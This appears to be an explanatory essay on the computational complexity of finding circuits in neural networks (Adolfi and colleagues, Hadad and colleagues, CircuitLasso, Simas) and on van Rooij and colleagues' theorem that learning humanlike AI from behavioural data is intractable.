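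For ablation and clamping, "global" means that the same intervention changes the output on every possible input. Adolfi and colleagues have proved the gap between local and global difficulty only for sufficient circuits, but they conjecture that it also exists for ablation, clamping and other queries.

Unless FPT = W[1], none of the hard queries is fixed-parameter tractable when the parameters are the network's depth, its largest weight and the number of units to find or remove. Clamping is hard even with a single hidden layer. The proofs for clamping and patching use networks with many inputs, so they do not show whether these queries are easier with few inputs.

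Necessary circuits are harder to check than the others, even on one input, because a proposed circuit must share a unit with every sufficient circuit, and there may be exponentially many of them. Hitting set, the problem of choosing k people who include a member of every committee, reduces almost directly to finding a necessary circuit. The network has one unit for each person and a separate route to the output for each committee, and a route works only if the units for all of that committee's members are present. A set of k units therefore blocks every route exactly when the corresponding k people include a member of every committee.

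The same methods apply to explanations based on a network's inputs. Suppose a network rejects a loan application, and the applicant wants to know which few facts in it guarantee a rejection whatever the other facts are. Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding these facts is NP-hard even for a network with one hidden layer, which strengthens earlier results.

### Approximating and counting

A researcher who can't find the smallest circuit efficiently might settle for a weaker guarantee. Three have already come up: a circuit within a fixed number of units of the smallest, a circuit within any chosen percentage of the smallest, and a fast algorithm that is wrong in only a small number of cases. Adolfi and colleagues also consider algorithms that are always fast and, on any given input, right with high probability, and algorithms that are always right and fast with high probability. They rule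 out all five for bounded sufficient circuits, ablation, clamping, patching and necessary circuits. For the algorithms that may sometimes be wrong or slow, they only sketch a proof, which depends on additional conjectures.

For ablation, clamping and patching, even approximating the smallest set has been proved hard. Unless FPT = W[1], no efficient algorithm can guarantee a set at most twice as large as the smallest, or within any other fixed multiple of its size. The same holds for necessary circuits unless P = NP.

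The proof for sufficient circuits does not rule out a fast method guaranteed to find one at most twice the smallest size, and it could not have done so with the networks it uses. These networks encode vertex cover with one unit per guest, two per feud and two others. A sufficient circuit must keep all the units that don't represent guests and, for each feud, the unit of at least one of the two guests involved. The smallest circuit therefore has 2f + k + 2 units, where f is the number of feuds and k is the smallest number of guests the doorman can turn away to keep every feuding pair apart. If every guest has at least one feud, there are at most 2f guests, so the entire network has at most 4f + 2 units, which is less than twice the minimum.

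This argument also assumes that every feud unit in a circuit stays connected to a guest unit. On the input in question, a feud unit outputs the same value whether or not any guest unit feeds it. Without this assumption, a circuit could drop all the guest units and still give the right output, so finding the smallest circuit would no longer solve the doorman's problem. The clique construction does not need this assumption, so the basic hardness result does not depend on it.

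Adolfi and colleagues also study how hard it is to count the sufficient circuits in a network, because a heuristic might easily find one if they were common. Exact counting is #P-hard, so a fast method for it would also solve every problem in NP and Σ₂ᵖ. Finding out whether sufficient circuits are common doesn't require an exact count. For a single input, a researcher could draw circuits of a given size at random and see how many reproduce the output. This would show whether such circuits are common, but it could miss them entirely if they are very rare.

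### What researchers can find quickly

The term "gnostic neuron" comes from an old idea in neuroscience that a single cell might respond only to one concept, such as one's grandmother. To find such units in a network, a researcher supplies examples of the concept, counterexamples and a threshold. The algorithm runs the network on each input and selects the units that reach the threshold on every example and on no counterexample. With 1,000 photographs of dogs and 1,000 others, this takes 2,000 runs. The query is easy because the algorithm can check each unit separately instead of searching through combinations of units.

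A unit may respond to dogs without affecting what the network does with them. Adolfi and colleagues note that the query could also require that silencing the unit changes some behaviour. It would remain tractable, since this only adds another quick check.

Robustness is tractable when the researcher tests only a small part of the network. To find out whether a behaviour survives damage to a set of 20 units, we can run the network with each possible combination of them removed, which takes about a million runs. The number of runs does not depend on the size of the network, although each run takes longer in a larger one. Testing 60 units this way would take about 10¹⁸ runs.

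The paper's main text says that this result also holds globally, but the proof also requires the number of inputs to be small. With 20 tested units and 20 binary inputs, trying every combination of units on every possible input would take about 10¹² runs.

#### The quasi-minimal search

Adolfi and colleagues adapted Ramaswamy's quasi-minimal circuits to artificial networks, along with the binary search that finds them. Each such circuit has a unit known to be indispensable, which they call the breaking point.

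Suppose a network has 1,024 units between its input and its output. For the input we are studying, the output is on with all of them present, and we suppose that it is off with none. We number the units in any order and first keep only units 1 to 512. If the output is now off, we continue the search between 512 and 1,024, and if it is on, between 0 and 512. The whole search might go like this:

| Test | Units kept | Output | Remaining range |
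|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 512 | Off | 512 to 1,024 |
| 2 | 1 to 768 | On | 512 to 768 |
| 3 | 1 to 640 | Off | 640 to 768 |
| 4 | 1 to 704 | On | 640 to 704 |
| 5 | 1 to 672 | Off | 672 to 704 |
| 6 | 1 to 688 | Off | 688 to 704 |
| 7 | 1 to 696 | Off | 696 to 704 |
| 8 | 1 to 700 | Off | 700 to 704 |
| 9 | 1 to 702 | On | 700 to 702 |
| 10 | 1 to 701 | On | 700 to 701 |

Units 1 to 701 turn the output on, but units 1 to 700 do not, so unit 701 is the breaking point of this circuit. The network's 1,024 units have about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ possible subsets, yet ten tests are always enough to find a breaking point, because each test halves the range left to search and 1,024 is 2¹⁰. The output may switch on and off several times as we add units, but the search still ends at a unit that switches it from off to on.

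The circuit we found contains 701 units, and nearly all of them may be unnecessary. Unit 701 may be able to turn the output on by itself, in which case the search could have returned a circuit with just one middle unit if unit 701 had come first in the order. Adolfi and colleagues suggest choosing the order with a heuristic, such as one based on gradients, which estimate how strongly each unit affects the output. This may produce smaller circuits, but it isn't guaranteed to.

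The method is also less informative when the behaviour consists of leaving the output off, because removing all the middle units may leave it off too. The published algorithm still finds a breaking point, since it eventually removes the output unit and counts that as a failure. But the breaking point may then be the output unit, in which case we learn nothing from finding it.

A similar search works for patching. Suppose we want a network to classify a photograph of a dog as a cat. The network outputs "dog" with no units patched, and "cat" when every unit's value is copied from a run on a cat photograph. Repeatedly halving the range between these two cases identifies a set of units that produces "cat" when patched, and one unit in the set that is indispensable to that result. The search also works for several dog photographs at once if we require the output "cat" for all of them.

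Neither search is fast globally, because each test would have to cover every possible input. Whether some other method would be fast is an open question.

#### What this suggests about existing methods

In 2023 Arthur Conmy and colleagues published a widely used algorithm for finding circuits automatically. It goes through the parts of a network one at a time and removes those that make little difference. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, so Adolfi and colleagues argue that it probably can't solve the queries they have proved hard, but that it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. They think this explains why such methods produce interesting circuits that often contain superfluous parts or fail on new inputs. This is a plausible interpretation of other researchers' experiments, but Adolfi and colleagues did not run a new test of it.

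The network with the driver, brake and release shows how this procedure can keep a superfluous part. If the algorithm tries removing the release first, the output goes off, so the algorithm keeps the release. It then removes the brake, which leaves the output on. The release is now superfluous, but the algorithm does not test it again.

A second pass would remove the release, but no one knows whether any efficient method can always find a minimal circuit when there is no limit on its size. The doorman's version of this task is easy. He first turns everyone away, then goes through the list and admits each person who has no feud with anyone already inside. The people left outside form a minimal set, because each of them has a feud with someone who got in. This works because admitting more people never settles a feud. Circuits lack this property, since removing a second unit can restore a behaviour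 that removing the first one destroyed.

### Which networks the proofs cover

The theorems concern circuits made of single units in multi-layer perceptrons. The hardness results apply to methods that must be correct for every such network, including networks built by hand to encode arbitrary data. They do not show that training produces networks like these hand-built ones.

Many of the proofs also restrict inputs and outputs to 0 and 1, which can itself make a problem hard. For example, finding the most profitable mix of products under linear constraints takes polynomial time if the quantities can be fractions, but is NP-hard if each must be 0 or 1. For the local circuit queries, restricting the inputs makes no difference, because the proofs can use networks in which the input has a weight of zero and therefore no effect.

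Continuous outputs could matter more, because a researcher might accept a circuit whose output is close to the network's but not identical. This is a different kind of approximation from accepting a larger circuit, and Adolfi and colleagues leave it for future work.

The paper also says that its results are relevant to the search for neuron-level circuits in transformers, because transformers contain multi-layer perceptrons. A method that worked on every transformer would have to work even on one whose attention heads contribute nothing and whose perceptrons encode a hard problem. This is a good reason to expect the search to be hard in transformers too, but the paper only remarks on it and does not prove it. A full proof would have to fit the hard network into a transformer's alternating layers, including the connections that carry information past each layer. Even that proof would not cover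 queries about whole attention heads, which are different problems.

The fast algorithms are easier to transfer, because they only require running the model and reading, switching off or replacing the values of its parts. In a model with 144 attention heads, for example, finding a quasi-minimal circuit of heads would take at most eight tests, provided the behaviour disappears when all the heads are off.

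## What does the cognitive-science lineage add, and how much do worst-case results matter?

Adolfi and colleagues' proofs rely on standard tools from computer science, which researchers with no ties to cognitive science had already used to study how hard it is to explain a neural network's decisions. The results on circuits might therefore have appeared without cognitive science. The results also concern the worst case, and sceptics doubt that trained networks come close to it.

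### Explaining decisions and finding circuits

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares how hard it is to explain individual decisions by different kinds of model. One question it considers is which facts about an input are enough to settle the decision, whatever the other facts are. This is easy to answer for a linear model. Suppose a bank approves a loan if the applicant scores at least ten points, with eight for having a job, five for savings, three for owning a home and one for an old bank account. For an applicant who has all four, we can find the fewest facts that guarantee approval by adding up the largest scores until the total is at least ten. Here, those facts are the job and the savings.

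This shortcut fails for a multi-layer perceptron because the importance of one fact can depend on the others, and the question becomes NP-hard. Barceló and colleagues use such differences in computational complexity to make precise the claim that linear models are more interpretable than neural networks.

In 2024 Shahaf Bassan, Guy Amir and Guy Katz extended this work by comparing local and global explanations, a distinction that Adolfi and colleagues adapted for circuits. The global question is which facts the bank's model needs to decide every possible application. For neural networks, this is easier in theory than explaining a single decision, because it is coNP-complete instead of Σ₂ᵖ-complete. If every combination of facts can occur, there is only one smallest set, which contains each fact that can change a decision. For a single applicant, several different sets may each be enough,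 and we have to search among them for the smallest.

For circuits the order is reversed, and the global query is harder than the local one. Because units can replace each other, a global query can still leave a choice between rival circuits. In the toy network, for example, units 1 and 3 together reproduce the output on every input, and so do units 2 and 3. Extending the results about inputs would not have predicted the difficulty of circuit queries.

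Both groups use parameterized complexity, so cognitive scientists did not introduce it to the field. Barceló and colleagues used it to compare networks of different depths, and their results suggest that shallow networks are more interpretable than deep ones. Adolfi and colleagues used it to look for conditions that make the task feasible, as van Rooij does with theories of the mind. For sufficient circuits, they proved that the query stays hard even when 12 features of the network and the circuit, including depth, are all small.

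The groups differ most in how much attention they pay to the purpose of an explanation. Barceló and colleagues use questions about inputs to rank kinds of model. Adolfi and colleagues start with what a researcher might want to do with a circuit, such as predict or switch off a behaviour. They call these uses "affordances", a term from the psychology of perception for what an object allows someone to do. Knowing the circuit's intended use helps when a query is intractable, because the researcher can look for an easier query that serves the same purpose.

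Someone would probably have analysed circuit queries even without cognitive science. Bernardo Subercaseaux, one of Barceló's co-authors, identified them as an open problem in 2020, though Adolfi and colleagues' first results for artificial networks appeared only in 2024. Of the lineage's contributions, the quasi-minimal circuit seems the one computer scientists were least likely to reach by themselves, since Ramaswamy devised it for experiments on animal brains.

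### Why an intractable query refutes nothing

People do see analogies, so van Rooij can fault a theory that implies seeing them is intractable. But as far as anyone knows, no researcher can find the smallest sufficient circuit in every network. A proof that this task is intractable therefore doesn't contradict any observation or refute any theory about the network, though it does give researchers a reason to change the query.

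It can still refute a claim about a *method*. If a company announced a fast tool that always finds the smallest circuit, we could reject the claim without testing the tool, assuming P ≠ NP. Van Rooij's original argument also still applies to theories of what a network computes, because the network actually exercises its capacities.

The standard for a good revision is also different. A psychologist who replaces an intractable theory with a tractable one must still describe what people compute, so the new theory can be false. A circuit query is a question, which can't be false, so a revised query should be judged by whether its answer is useful. An engineer who wants to switch off a behaviour gets little from a quasi-minimal circuit, because ablating its breaking point disables that circuit but another may take over, as unit 2 does for unit 1 in the toy network. The same circuit may be enough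 for a researcher who only wants a unit at which to start studying the behaviour.

Heuristics are also easier to defend. Van Rooij's objection to pairing an intractable theory with a fast heuristic does not apply to a researcher who uses a heuristic to look for any circuit small enough to study. It does apply if the researcher presents the result as *the* circuit for a behaviour, or as the smallest one, because the heuristic guarantees neither.

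Three parts of van Rooij's method are still useful for interpreting networks. The simplest is stating the problem exactly. Two methods may return different circuits for the same behaviour without contradicting each other, if one searched for units that are sufficient on their own and the other for units whose removal changes the output.

Another is to find out where the difficulty comes from. For example, circuit queries stay hard in shallow networks, so efforts to make these queries easier should focus on something other than reducing depth.

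Researchers can also ask whether a parameter is small in practice. Adolfi and colleagues want theorists and experimenters to work together, using experiments to find candidate features for analysis and then to test whether those features stay small in real applications. Engineers, unlike psychologists, can also try to make a parameter small by training the network differently.

### Do trained networks resemble the worst case?

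A natural objection to the hardness results is that any broad enough class of problems contains some very hard ones. The networks in the proofs encode arbitrary guest lists, and there is no obvious reason that training a network to recognise traffic signs would produce a similar network. NP-complete problems are also often manageable in practice, as satisfiability solvers show.

Adolfi and colleagues reply that we know too little about typical circuit queries to assume they are easy. Worst-case analysis identifies the queries that researchers can solve without any such assumption. They also cite evidence from complexity theory that heuristics for intractable problems are more limited than people often assume. They accept that trained networks might have internal structure that makes circuits easy to find, such as high redundancy, but say the evidence so far is against it.

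That evidence comes from existing heuristics, such as the automated method of Conmy and colleagues. According to Adolfi and colleagues, this method produces bloated and unreliable circuits because it is suited only to quasi-minimal queries, and its performance varies greatly between tasks and settings.

They go further and say that experiments suggest worst-case analysis captures a lower bound on real-world difficulty. A worst-case theorem can't establish this, because a particular network may be much easier than the hardest one. The claim therefore depends entirely on the experiments, whose results have other possible explanations. A heuristic might produce a bad circuit because the query is hard for that network, because the researchers tested the circuit on too few inputs, or because the network has no small circuit for the behaviour. To distinguish these explanations, we need experiments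 that change one thing at a time.

### The same search with a stricter test

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) ran an experiment of this kind in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*. All three are at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, and Katz and Bassan also work on the complexity of explaining decisions. The paper adopts the quasi-minimal circuit from Adolfi and colleagues' framework, extends the binary search that finds it and defines stronger kinds of minimality.

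Hadad and colleagues' basic search, like Conmy and colleagues' method, goes through the network's parts once and removes each one if the remaining circuit still passes a test. In one version, the circuit passes if its output scores stay close to the network's on a sample of inputs. In the other, the scores must stay close on every input within a small distance of the sample. To check the second condition, Hadad and colleagues join the network to a copy of the circuit so that both receive the same input. They then use a verifier, a program that can prove bounds on a network's outputs over a continuous range of inputs, to bound the difference between the two outputs.

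They tried both versions on image classifiers for everyday objects (CIFAR-10), handwritten digits (MNIST), traffic signs (GTSRB) and aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet). The parts were single neurons for the digits. For the other three tasks, they were convolutional filters, which detect a pattern anywhere in an image. The table gives averages over about 100 circuits for each version.

| Dataset | Parts in circuit (sampled test) | Parts in circuit (verified test) | Sampled circuits that also hold on nearby inputs | Time (sampled test) | Time (verified test) |
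|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 180 s |

Every circuit from the verified version holds on nearby inputs, and these circuits are only slightly larger than the sampled ones. Both versions used the same search, so most of the sampled circuits failed because their test was too narrow. A simple greedy search could find small, robust circuits. This supports Adolfi and colleagues' view that local tests produce unreliable circuits, but it counts against using those failures as evidence that trained networks are hard cases. However, the stricter test took thousands of times longer and covered only small regions around the sampled inputs.

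Researchers also have to decide what values to give the parts outside the circuit. Hadad and colleagues set these to zero, and 38 to 58 per cent of the resulting circuits still worked when the outside parts took other values they could reach on nearby inputs. With average values, the range was 33 to 63 per cent. Circuits that the verifier had checked against all of these reachable values were again similar in size.

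#### When one pass is enough

Hadad and colleagues prove that the greedy search passes through a quasi-minimal circuit at some point, because any part the search cannot remove is a breaking point of the current circuit. The result supports Adolfi and colleagues' interpretation of such methods, at least for this idealised version.

Repeating the passes until no single part can be removed leaves a circuit in which every part is a breaking point. This circuit may still not be minimal. Suppose one unit gives the right answer and two others each reverse it whenever input A is 1, cancelling each other out. Removing only one of these two breaks the behaviour, but removing both preserves it.

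The stronger guarantees need more tests. For a network with 1,024 parts, the binary search needs about ten tests, a single greedy pass needs 1,024, and repeated passes need up to about a million. If a verifier took a minute per test, the binary search would take about ten minutes, the single pass about 17 hours, and repeated passes up to about two years.

A greedy search would always end in a minimal circuit if adding parts to a working circuit could never break it. Under the usual tests, adding parts can break a circuit, but Hadad and colleagues rule this out by requiring the circuit to work for every value that the parts outside it could reach on a given range of inputs.

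In the network with the driver, brake and release, the driver alone no longer passes the test, because the brake might be on. The driver and the release pass together, because the release disables the brake whatever its value. Adding the brake to this circuit can't make it fail, since the test has already covered every value the brake could take.

The proof that one greedy pass always finds a minimal circuit needs two conditions. The range of inputs used to set the parts outside the circuit must include every input on which the circuit has to match the network. Values that different parts reach on different inputs must also count as reachable together. The proof leaves open whether an efficient method can always find a minimal circuit under the ordinary test. The new method is not efficient in the theoretical sense, because each verification is NP-hard in the worst case.

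#### Looking for the smallest circuit

Hadad and colleagues look for the smallest circuit by treating the search as a hitting set problem, with "blocking sets" in place of committees. A blocking set is a group of parts that can break the behaviour if they take other values. Under the new test, a set of parts is a working circuit exactly when it includes at least one member of every blocking set, so the smallest circuit is the smallest set that does this.

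Listing every blocking set would take too long, so they list only those with at most three parts and give the resulting hitting set problem to a solver. Any working circuit must include a member of each listed set, so the solver's answer can't be larger than the smallest circuit. In some runs, the greedy search had already found a circuit the same size as the solver's answer, which proves that no smaller one existed. In others, the solver's answer passed the test itself, so it was a smallest circuit.

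This is good evidence that an NP-hard circuit query can be manageable on a real trained network. It also shows why a parameter's size matters. A network with 100 parts has 166,750 groups of up to three parts, but about 2 × 10¹³ groups of up to ten. The method is practical only if small blocking sets determine the answer, and Hadad and colleagues report that they often do. But this isn't fixed-parameter tractability, because the exponent on the number of parts grows with the size of the blocking sets.

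They use small image classifiers of the kind found in verification competitions and acknowledge that verifiers can't yet handle the most advanced models. The experiments don't show how fast the difficulty grows with network size. Researchers could measure this by solving the same query exactly on trained networks of increasing size and timing each run.

### A faster search for approximate circuits

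Other recent papers cite the framework, including *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025), but a citation alone doesn't show that researchers use the framework. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses efficient circuit discovery without using or citing it. Its method, CircuitLasso, records a model's activity on many inputs, without needing to switch any part off, and uses regression to predict the activity of later parts from that of earlier ones. A penalty removes weak connections, and the remaining ones form the circuit.

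They tested CircuitLasso on 17 tasks from InterpBench, a collection of transformers whose true circuits are known. They measured error by structural Hamming distance, roughly the number of connections on which two circuits differ. CircuitLasso had an average error of 3.16 and took 16.3 seconds per task. The most accurate existing method in the comparison, which estimates the effects of interventions from gradients, had an average error of 2.98 and took 49.1 seconds. A non-linear version of CircuitLasso reduced the error to 2.84 but took 3.7 times as long.

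These results show that fast heuristics can come close to a known circuit, but they do little to settle the worst-case dispute. Sixteen of the 17 tasks are synthetic, with circuits that the designers chose in advance, so they don't show whether ordinary training produces helpful structure. Yin and colleagues also analyse how much computation is needed, but only for their own algorithm and a competing one, whereas a hardness proof concerns every algorithm that could solve a query.

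CircuitLasso also solves a different problem from the sufficient circuit query. It identifies parts with related activity, without requiring them to reproduce the behaviour on their own. Related activity can be misleading. In GPT-2 small, an early language model, the method linked a feature for words such as "himself" with one for hunger and thirst. Yin and colleagues think this link is spurious and probably comes from sentences in the data that contain both.

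Such a method may still be good enough for some purposes. In one test, Yin and colleagues trained classifiers to identify people's professions from biographies in which gender was a misleading clue, then used regression to find features that might carry information about gender. They removed the features they judged to be gender-related and retrained the classifier. With the language model Gemma-2-9B, this gave 96.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 96.0 per cent for an existing method based on interventions, and finding the features took 107 seconds instead of 908. However, the test used features from a single layer, so it is better evidence for the value of the regression than for the value of the circuits.

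### Passing a test set and working on every input

*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) studies when an input can be removed from a system without changing its decisions. The paper cites Adolfi and colleagues to distinguish its task from theirs, which is selecting a circuit inside a network. It does not use their framework, but it gives an unusually exact example of the gap between local and global results.

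The example is a trained classifier for handwritten digits that divides each image into 16 blocks, each with four possible values. On 510 distinct test images, 11 blocks are enough to reproduce every decision. Over all 4¹⁶ (about 4.3 billion) possible images, reproducing every decision takes 15. For each of the four additional blocks, Simas gives a pair of images that shows why the block is needed.

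Many of those 4.3 billion images look nothing like a digit. The 11 blocks may be enough in practice if the classifier will only receive scanned digits, but they are not enough if anyone can send it any image. The importance of a global guarantee therefore depends on which inputs the system will receive, and complexity theory can't determine that.

Checking whether even one input is removable is coNP-complete in general, but Simas does it for this classifier without going through every image. The classifier's decision rules divide the possible images into groups, each with a single prediction. Comparing these groups in pairs is enough to check a proposed removal. The removal is unsafe if two groups with different predictions could contain images that match on all the remaining blocks.

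Adolfi and colleagues advise exploiting the structure of real networks, but this is harder to do than in Simas's example. Reading a decision rule is enough to tell which inputs it covers, whereas a neural network's weights do not directly show which combinations of units are enough to produce a behaviour.

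## How do van Rooij and colleagues argue that humanlike AI is intractable to learn?

Circuit queries start from a trained network. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, looked instead at the training itself and concluded that training a humanlike system from examples of human behaviour is intractable. Four of the six authors had worked on the earlier proofs about how hard it is to explain minds and brains.

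Van Rooij and colleagues dispute the view that human-level AI is inevitable and will soon arrive through machine learning. By "human-level" they mean domain-general. A person can play chess, work out why the opponent has left the room angrily, and later use the scene in a novel. Many people who expect such a machine start from computationalism, the view that human cognition is a form of computation, and infer that engineers will be able to reproduce it. Van Rooij and colleagues accept computationalism but reject the inference, because something can be possible in principle and still take more time or data than anyone will ever have.

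### What Dr Ingenia has to do

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, as a counterpart to Dr Conjectura, their imaginary scientist who looks for explanations of behaviour. Ingenia collects examples of what people did in particular situations and has to turn them into a program that behaves as people do. Conjectura needed an explanation that fitted the data already collected. Ingenia doesn't need to explain anything, but her program has to work in situations that were not in her data.

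Van Rooij and colleagues make her job much easier than a real engineer's:

- She can sample at random, and without bias, from the true distribution of human behaviour.
- Her data contain no errors or irrelevant details. Real engineers mostly use material from the internet that has lost its context, and they often don't know who produced it or in what situation.
- She can use any learning method at no cost, including methods that nobody has invented yet.
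- A program that does what she wants definitely exists, because human cognition is itself assumed to be a computation.
- Her program only has to be slightly better than chance, and her method may fail on most attempts.

Van Rooij and colleagues make these concessions to obtain a lower bound on the task's difficulty. They argue that if the task is intractable even under ideal conditions, it must be at least as hard under real ones.

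To make the task precise, they describe each situation by a string of n bits and call the set of all possible behaviours B. For each situation s, some of these behaviours, Bₛ, are ones that people might display. The problem, AI-by-Learning, is then:

- **Given:** a whole number K and a way of sampling from a distribution D of situations and behaviours.
- **Find:** a description, at most K long, of an algorithm A that, with probability at least δ(n), satisfies Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

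K is the memory Ingenia has for storing the program. The left side of the inequality is the probability that the program does something humanlike in a randomly drawn situation. The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the probability that a behaviour picked at random would be humanlike, so ε(n) is the margin by which the program beats chance. δ(n) is the probability that the learning method produces such a program. Both ε(n) and δ(n) must be non-negligible, which means they may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed d.

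This is a very low standard. Suppose there are 100 possible behaviours and people might display any of five in each situation. A program that picks at random is humanlike 5 per cent of the time. If the required margin is 1/n and a situation takes 1,000 bits to describe, about as much as 125 characters of text, then Ingenia's program only has to be humanlike 5.1 per cent of the time. If δ(n) is also 1/n, a method that produces a useless program 999 times out of 1,000 still solves the problem. Any method that reliably produced a better imitation would also meet this standard, so if this version is intractable, the more demanding ones are too.

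Ingenia writes her programs in a language of her choice, which might describe only neural networks. Van Rooij and colleagues require only that the language can express simple feedforward networks, logical circuits or finite state machines, devices that move between a limited number of internal states. The theorem doesn't need a stronger requirement, though they think one would be justified. Their reason is that people can in principle have infinitely many different thoughts and carry out any computation with pen and paper. Neerlandistiek (2024), an online journal of Dutch studies, reported that van Rooij presented the result in a talk as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models".

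The language may also be restricted to programs that run in polynomial time, so the difficulty lies in finding the right program, not in running it. Van Rooij has long defended the Tractable Cognition thesis, which holds that human cognition is itself tractable. The intractability result is compatible with this thesis because a mind could run quickly and still be infeasible to learn from examples of its behavior.

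### The Ingenia theorem

The theorem is that AI-by-Learning is intractable. Its proof is a reduction from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which van Rooij and colleagues describe as somewhat unnatural and as having no special connection to human cognition:

- **Given:** a whole number k, a way of sampling pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit, and a promise that one of two cases holds. In case 1, some efficient program of size at most k predicts y from x perfectly. In case 2, no program of size at most k, efficient or not, is right with probability greater than 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−δ)), where δ is an arbitrary constant between 0 and 1.
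- **Decide:** which case holds.

The constant δ is unrelated to the success probability δ(n) in Ingenia's problem. If δ is 1/2 and n is 100, the limit in case 2 is 1/2 + 1/2¹⁰, or about 50.1 per cent. When n is 10,000, the best short program beats a coin toss by at most 1/2¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹.

These two cases may be hard to tell apart, even though one allows perfect prediction and the other allows almost none. Encryption suggests why. Suppose someone encrypts x with a secret key, and y is the first bit of the result. A short program that contains the key predicts every y correctly, but to anyone without the key, the values of y look like coin tosses. A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, far too many to try, so it can be hard to find out whether a perfect program exists even when we know it would be short.

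Van Rooij and colleagues derive the hardness of Perfect-vs-Chance from a result by Hirahara (2022), so it doesn't depend on any particular cipher. In *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, Hirahara proved that learning efficient programs is NP-hard. Ker-I Ko had raised this as an open question around 1990 and had shown that no proof could settle it if the same proof would still work when every computer could look up the answers to some extra problem. Many standard arguments in complexity theory would still work in that situation, but Hirahara's proof does not.

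The rest of the proof shows that a fast method for Ingenia's problem would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance. Suppose such a method exists. We could then use it as follows:

1. Treat each string x as a situation, and the bits 0 and 1 as the only two possible behaviours. One of them counts as humanlike in each situation, so chance is 1/2. Set K equal to k.
2. Run the learning method, and whenever it asks for an example of human behaviour, give it a sampled pair (x, y).
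3. Test the resulting program on new pairs and record how often it predicts y correctly.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times and keep the best score.
5. If the best score is clearly above 1/2, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that no program of the permitted size does noticeably better than chance.

To see why this works, take n = 100 again and suppose that the method's margin and success probability are both 1/n. In case 1, each run has at least a 1 per cent chance of producing a program that is right 51 per cent of the time, so the probability that all 500 runs fail to do so is at most 0.99⁵⁰⁰, which is less than 1 per cent. In case 2, no program of the permitted size is right more than about 50.1 per cent of the time, so no run can produce one that is. A million new pairs per program are enough to tell 51 per cent from 50.1 per cent, even though we are taking the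 highest of 500 scores.

As n grows, the limit in case 2 approaches 1/2 much faster than the method's margin shrinks, so the two cases remain distinguishable. The numbers of runs and tests need to grow only polynomially. A fast method for AI-by-Learning would therefore give a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance, which contradicts the hardness of that problem.

Both Hirahara's reduction and this procedure use randomness and can occasionally give a wrong answer. The theorem therefore depends on a slightly stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, written NP ⊄ BPP. Under this assumption, some problems in NP have no polynomial-time algorithm, even one that uses randomness and is rarely wrong. Most complexity theorists believe this because they suspect that any problem solvable in polynomial time with randomness is also solvable in polynomial time without it.

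The argument depends on the size limit. In case 2, a program longer than k might predict y well, and if the learning method returned one, the procedure would give the wrong answer. The proof sketch therefore doesn't rule out a method that needs much more memory than the shortest suitable program. Van Rooij and colleagues point out that Ingenia can always buy more memory, which gives her a new instance of the problem with a larger K. The theorem applies to methods that must work for every K, so it doesn't determine whether the new instance is easier.

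The method must also work for every distribution that the problem allows, since D is part of the input. The "situations" and "behaviours" in the proof are arbitrary bits with no link to people. Guerzhoy (2024) objects in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that learning from human behaviour in particular might be easier.

### From the theorem to "inevitable" AI and decoys

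Van Rooij and colleagues first use the theorem against the claim that human-level AI is inevitable. They treat building such an AI as a search through possible programs. They argue that anyone who says this search is bound to succeed in practice is claiming to have a tractable procedure that provably finds the program if it exists. The theorem rules out such a procedure, so nobody can justify the claim.

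This argument works against anyone who means that success is guaranteed. It is weaker against someone who thinks humanlike AI is only likely, because people often solve problems without a method that is guaranteed to work, as programmers do with satisfiability. Van Rooij and colleagues also make the stronger claim that any system built within the next few decades or so is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind, or even like one coherent part of it. The theorem alone can't establish that probability, because it concerns what a method must do over all allowed inputs.

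Van Rooij and colleagues also conclude that existing AI systems can't be solutions to AI-by-Learning. Engineers made these systems in a realistic amount of time, so they either used a tractable procedure or cut a longer one short, and on this argument neither could produce a solution. Van Rooij and colleagues say the systems must therefore differ substantially from people, however impressive they look, and are at best "decoys". They also say the systems will be wrong in exponentially many situations and won't capture human behaviour even approximately.

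The two parts of that last claim are very different. There are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible situations of 100 bits, so a program wrong in only 1 per cent of them would be wrong in about 10²⁸. A program can therefore be wrong in exponentially many situations and still be right 99 per cent of the time. To be a decoy in the stronger sense, a system would have to fail Ingenia's standard, which is only slightly better than chance.

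Van Rooij and colleagues know that this seems to conflict with everyday experience of AI. They reply that the theorem predicts this conflict, because systems that look humanlike in casual tests prove not to be humanlike under rigorous testing. Their examples include a study by Adolfi, Bowers and Poeppel of where neural networks fail to match human speech recognition, and work by Schaeffer and colleagues suggesting that abilities that seem to emerge in larger models often reflect the choice of metric. Both appeared in 2023, so they are weak evidence about current models. Van Rooij and colleagues also say that anyone who finds an AI very humanlike is not testing it critically enough. This is sensible advice to experimenters, but if they treated it as a rule, no test result could count against the decoy conclusion.

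Van Rooij and colleagues argue that learning one capacity at a time, say language first, then perception, then planning, would not avoid the problem, because the pieces would still have to be combined. If learning each piece and combining them were both tractable, learning the whole would be tractable too, which contradicts the theorem. At least one of the two steps must therefore be intractable, but this argument doesn't establish which, so they need a separate argument for single capacities. They argue that language, reasoning and perception are already domain-general, since a person can talk or reason about almost anything, and so they think that modelling even one of these capacities raises the same difficulty.

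### Computation without "makeism"

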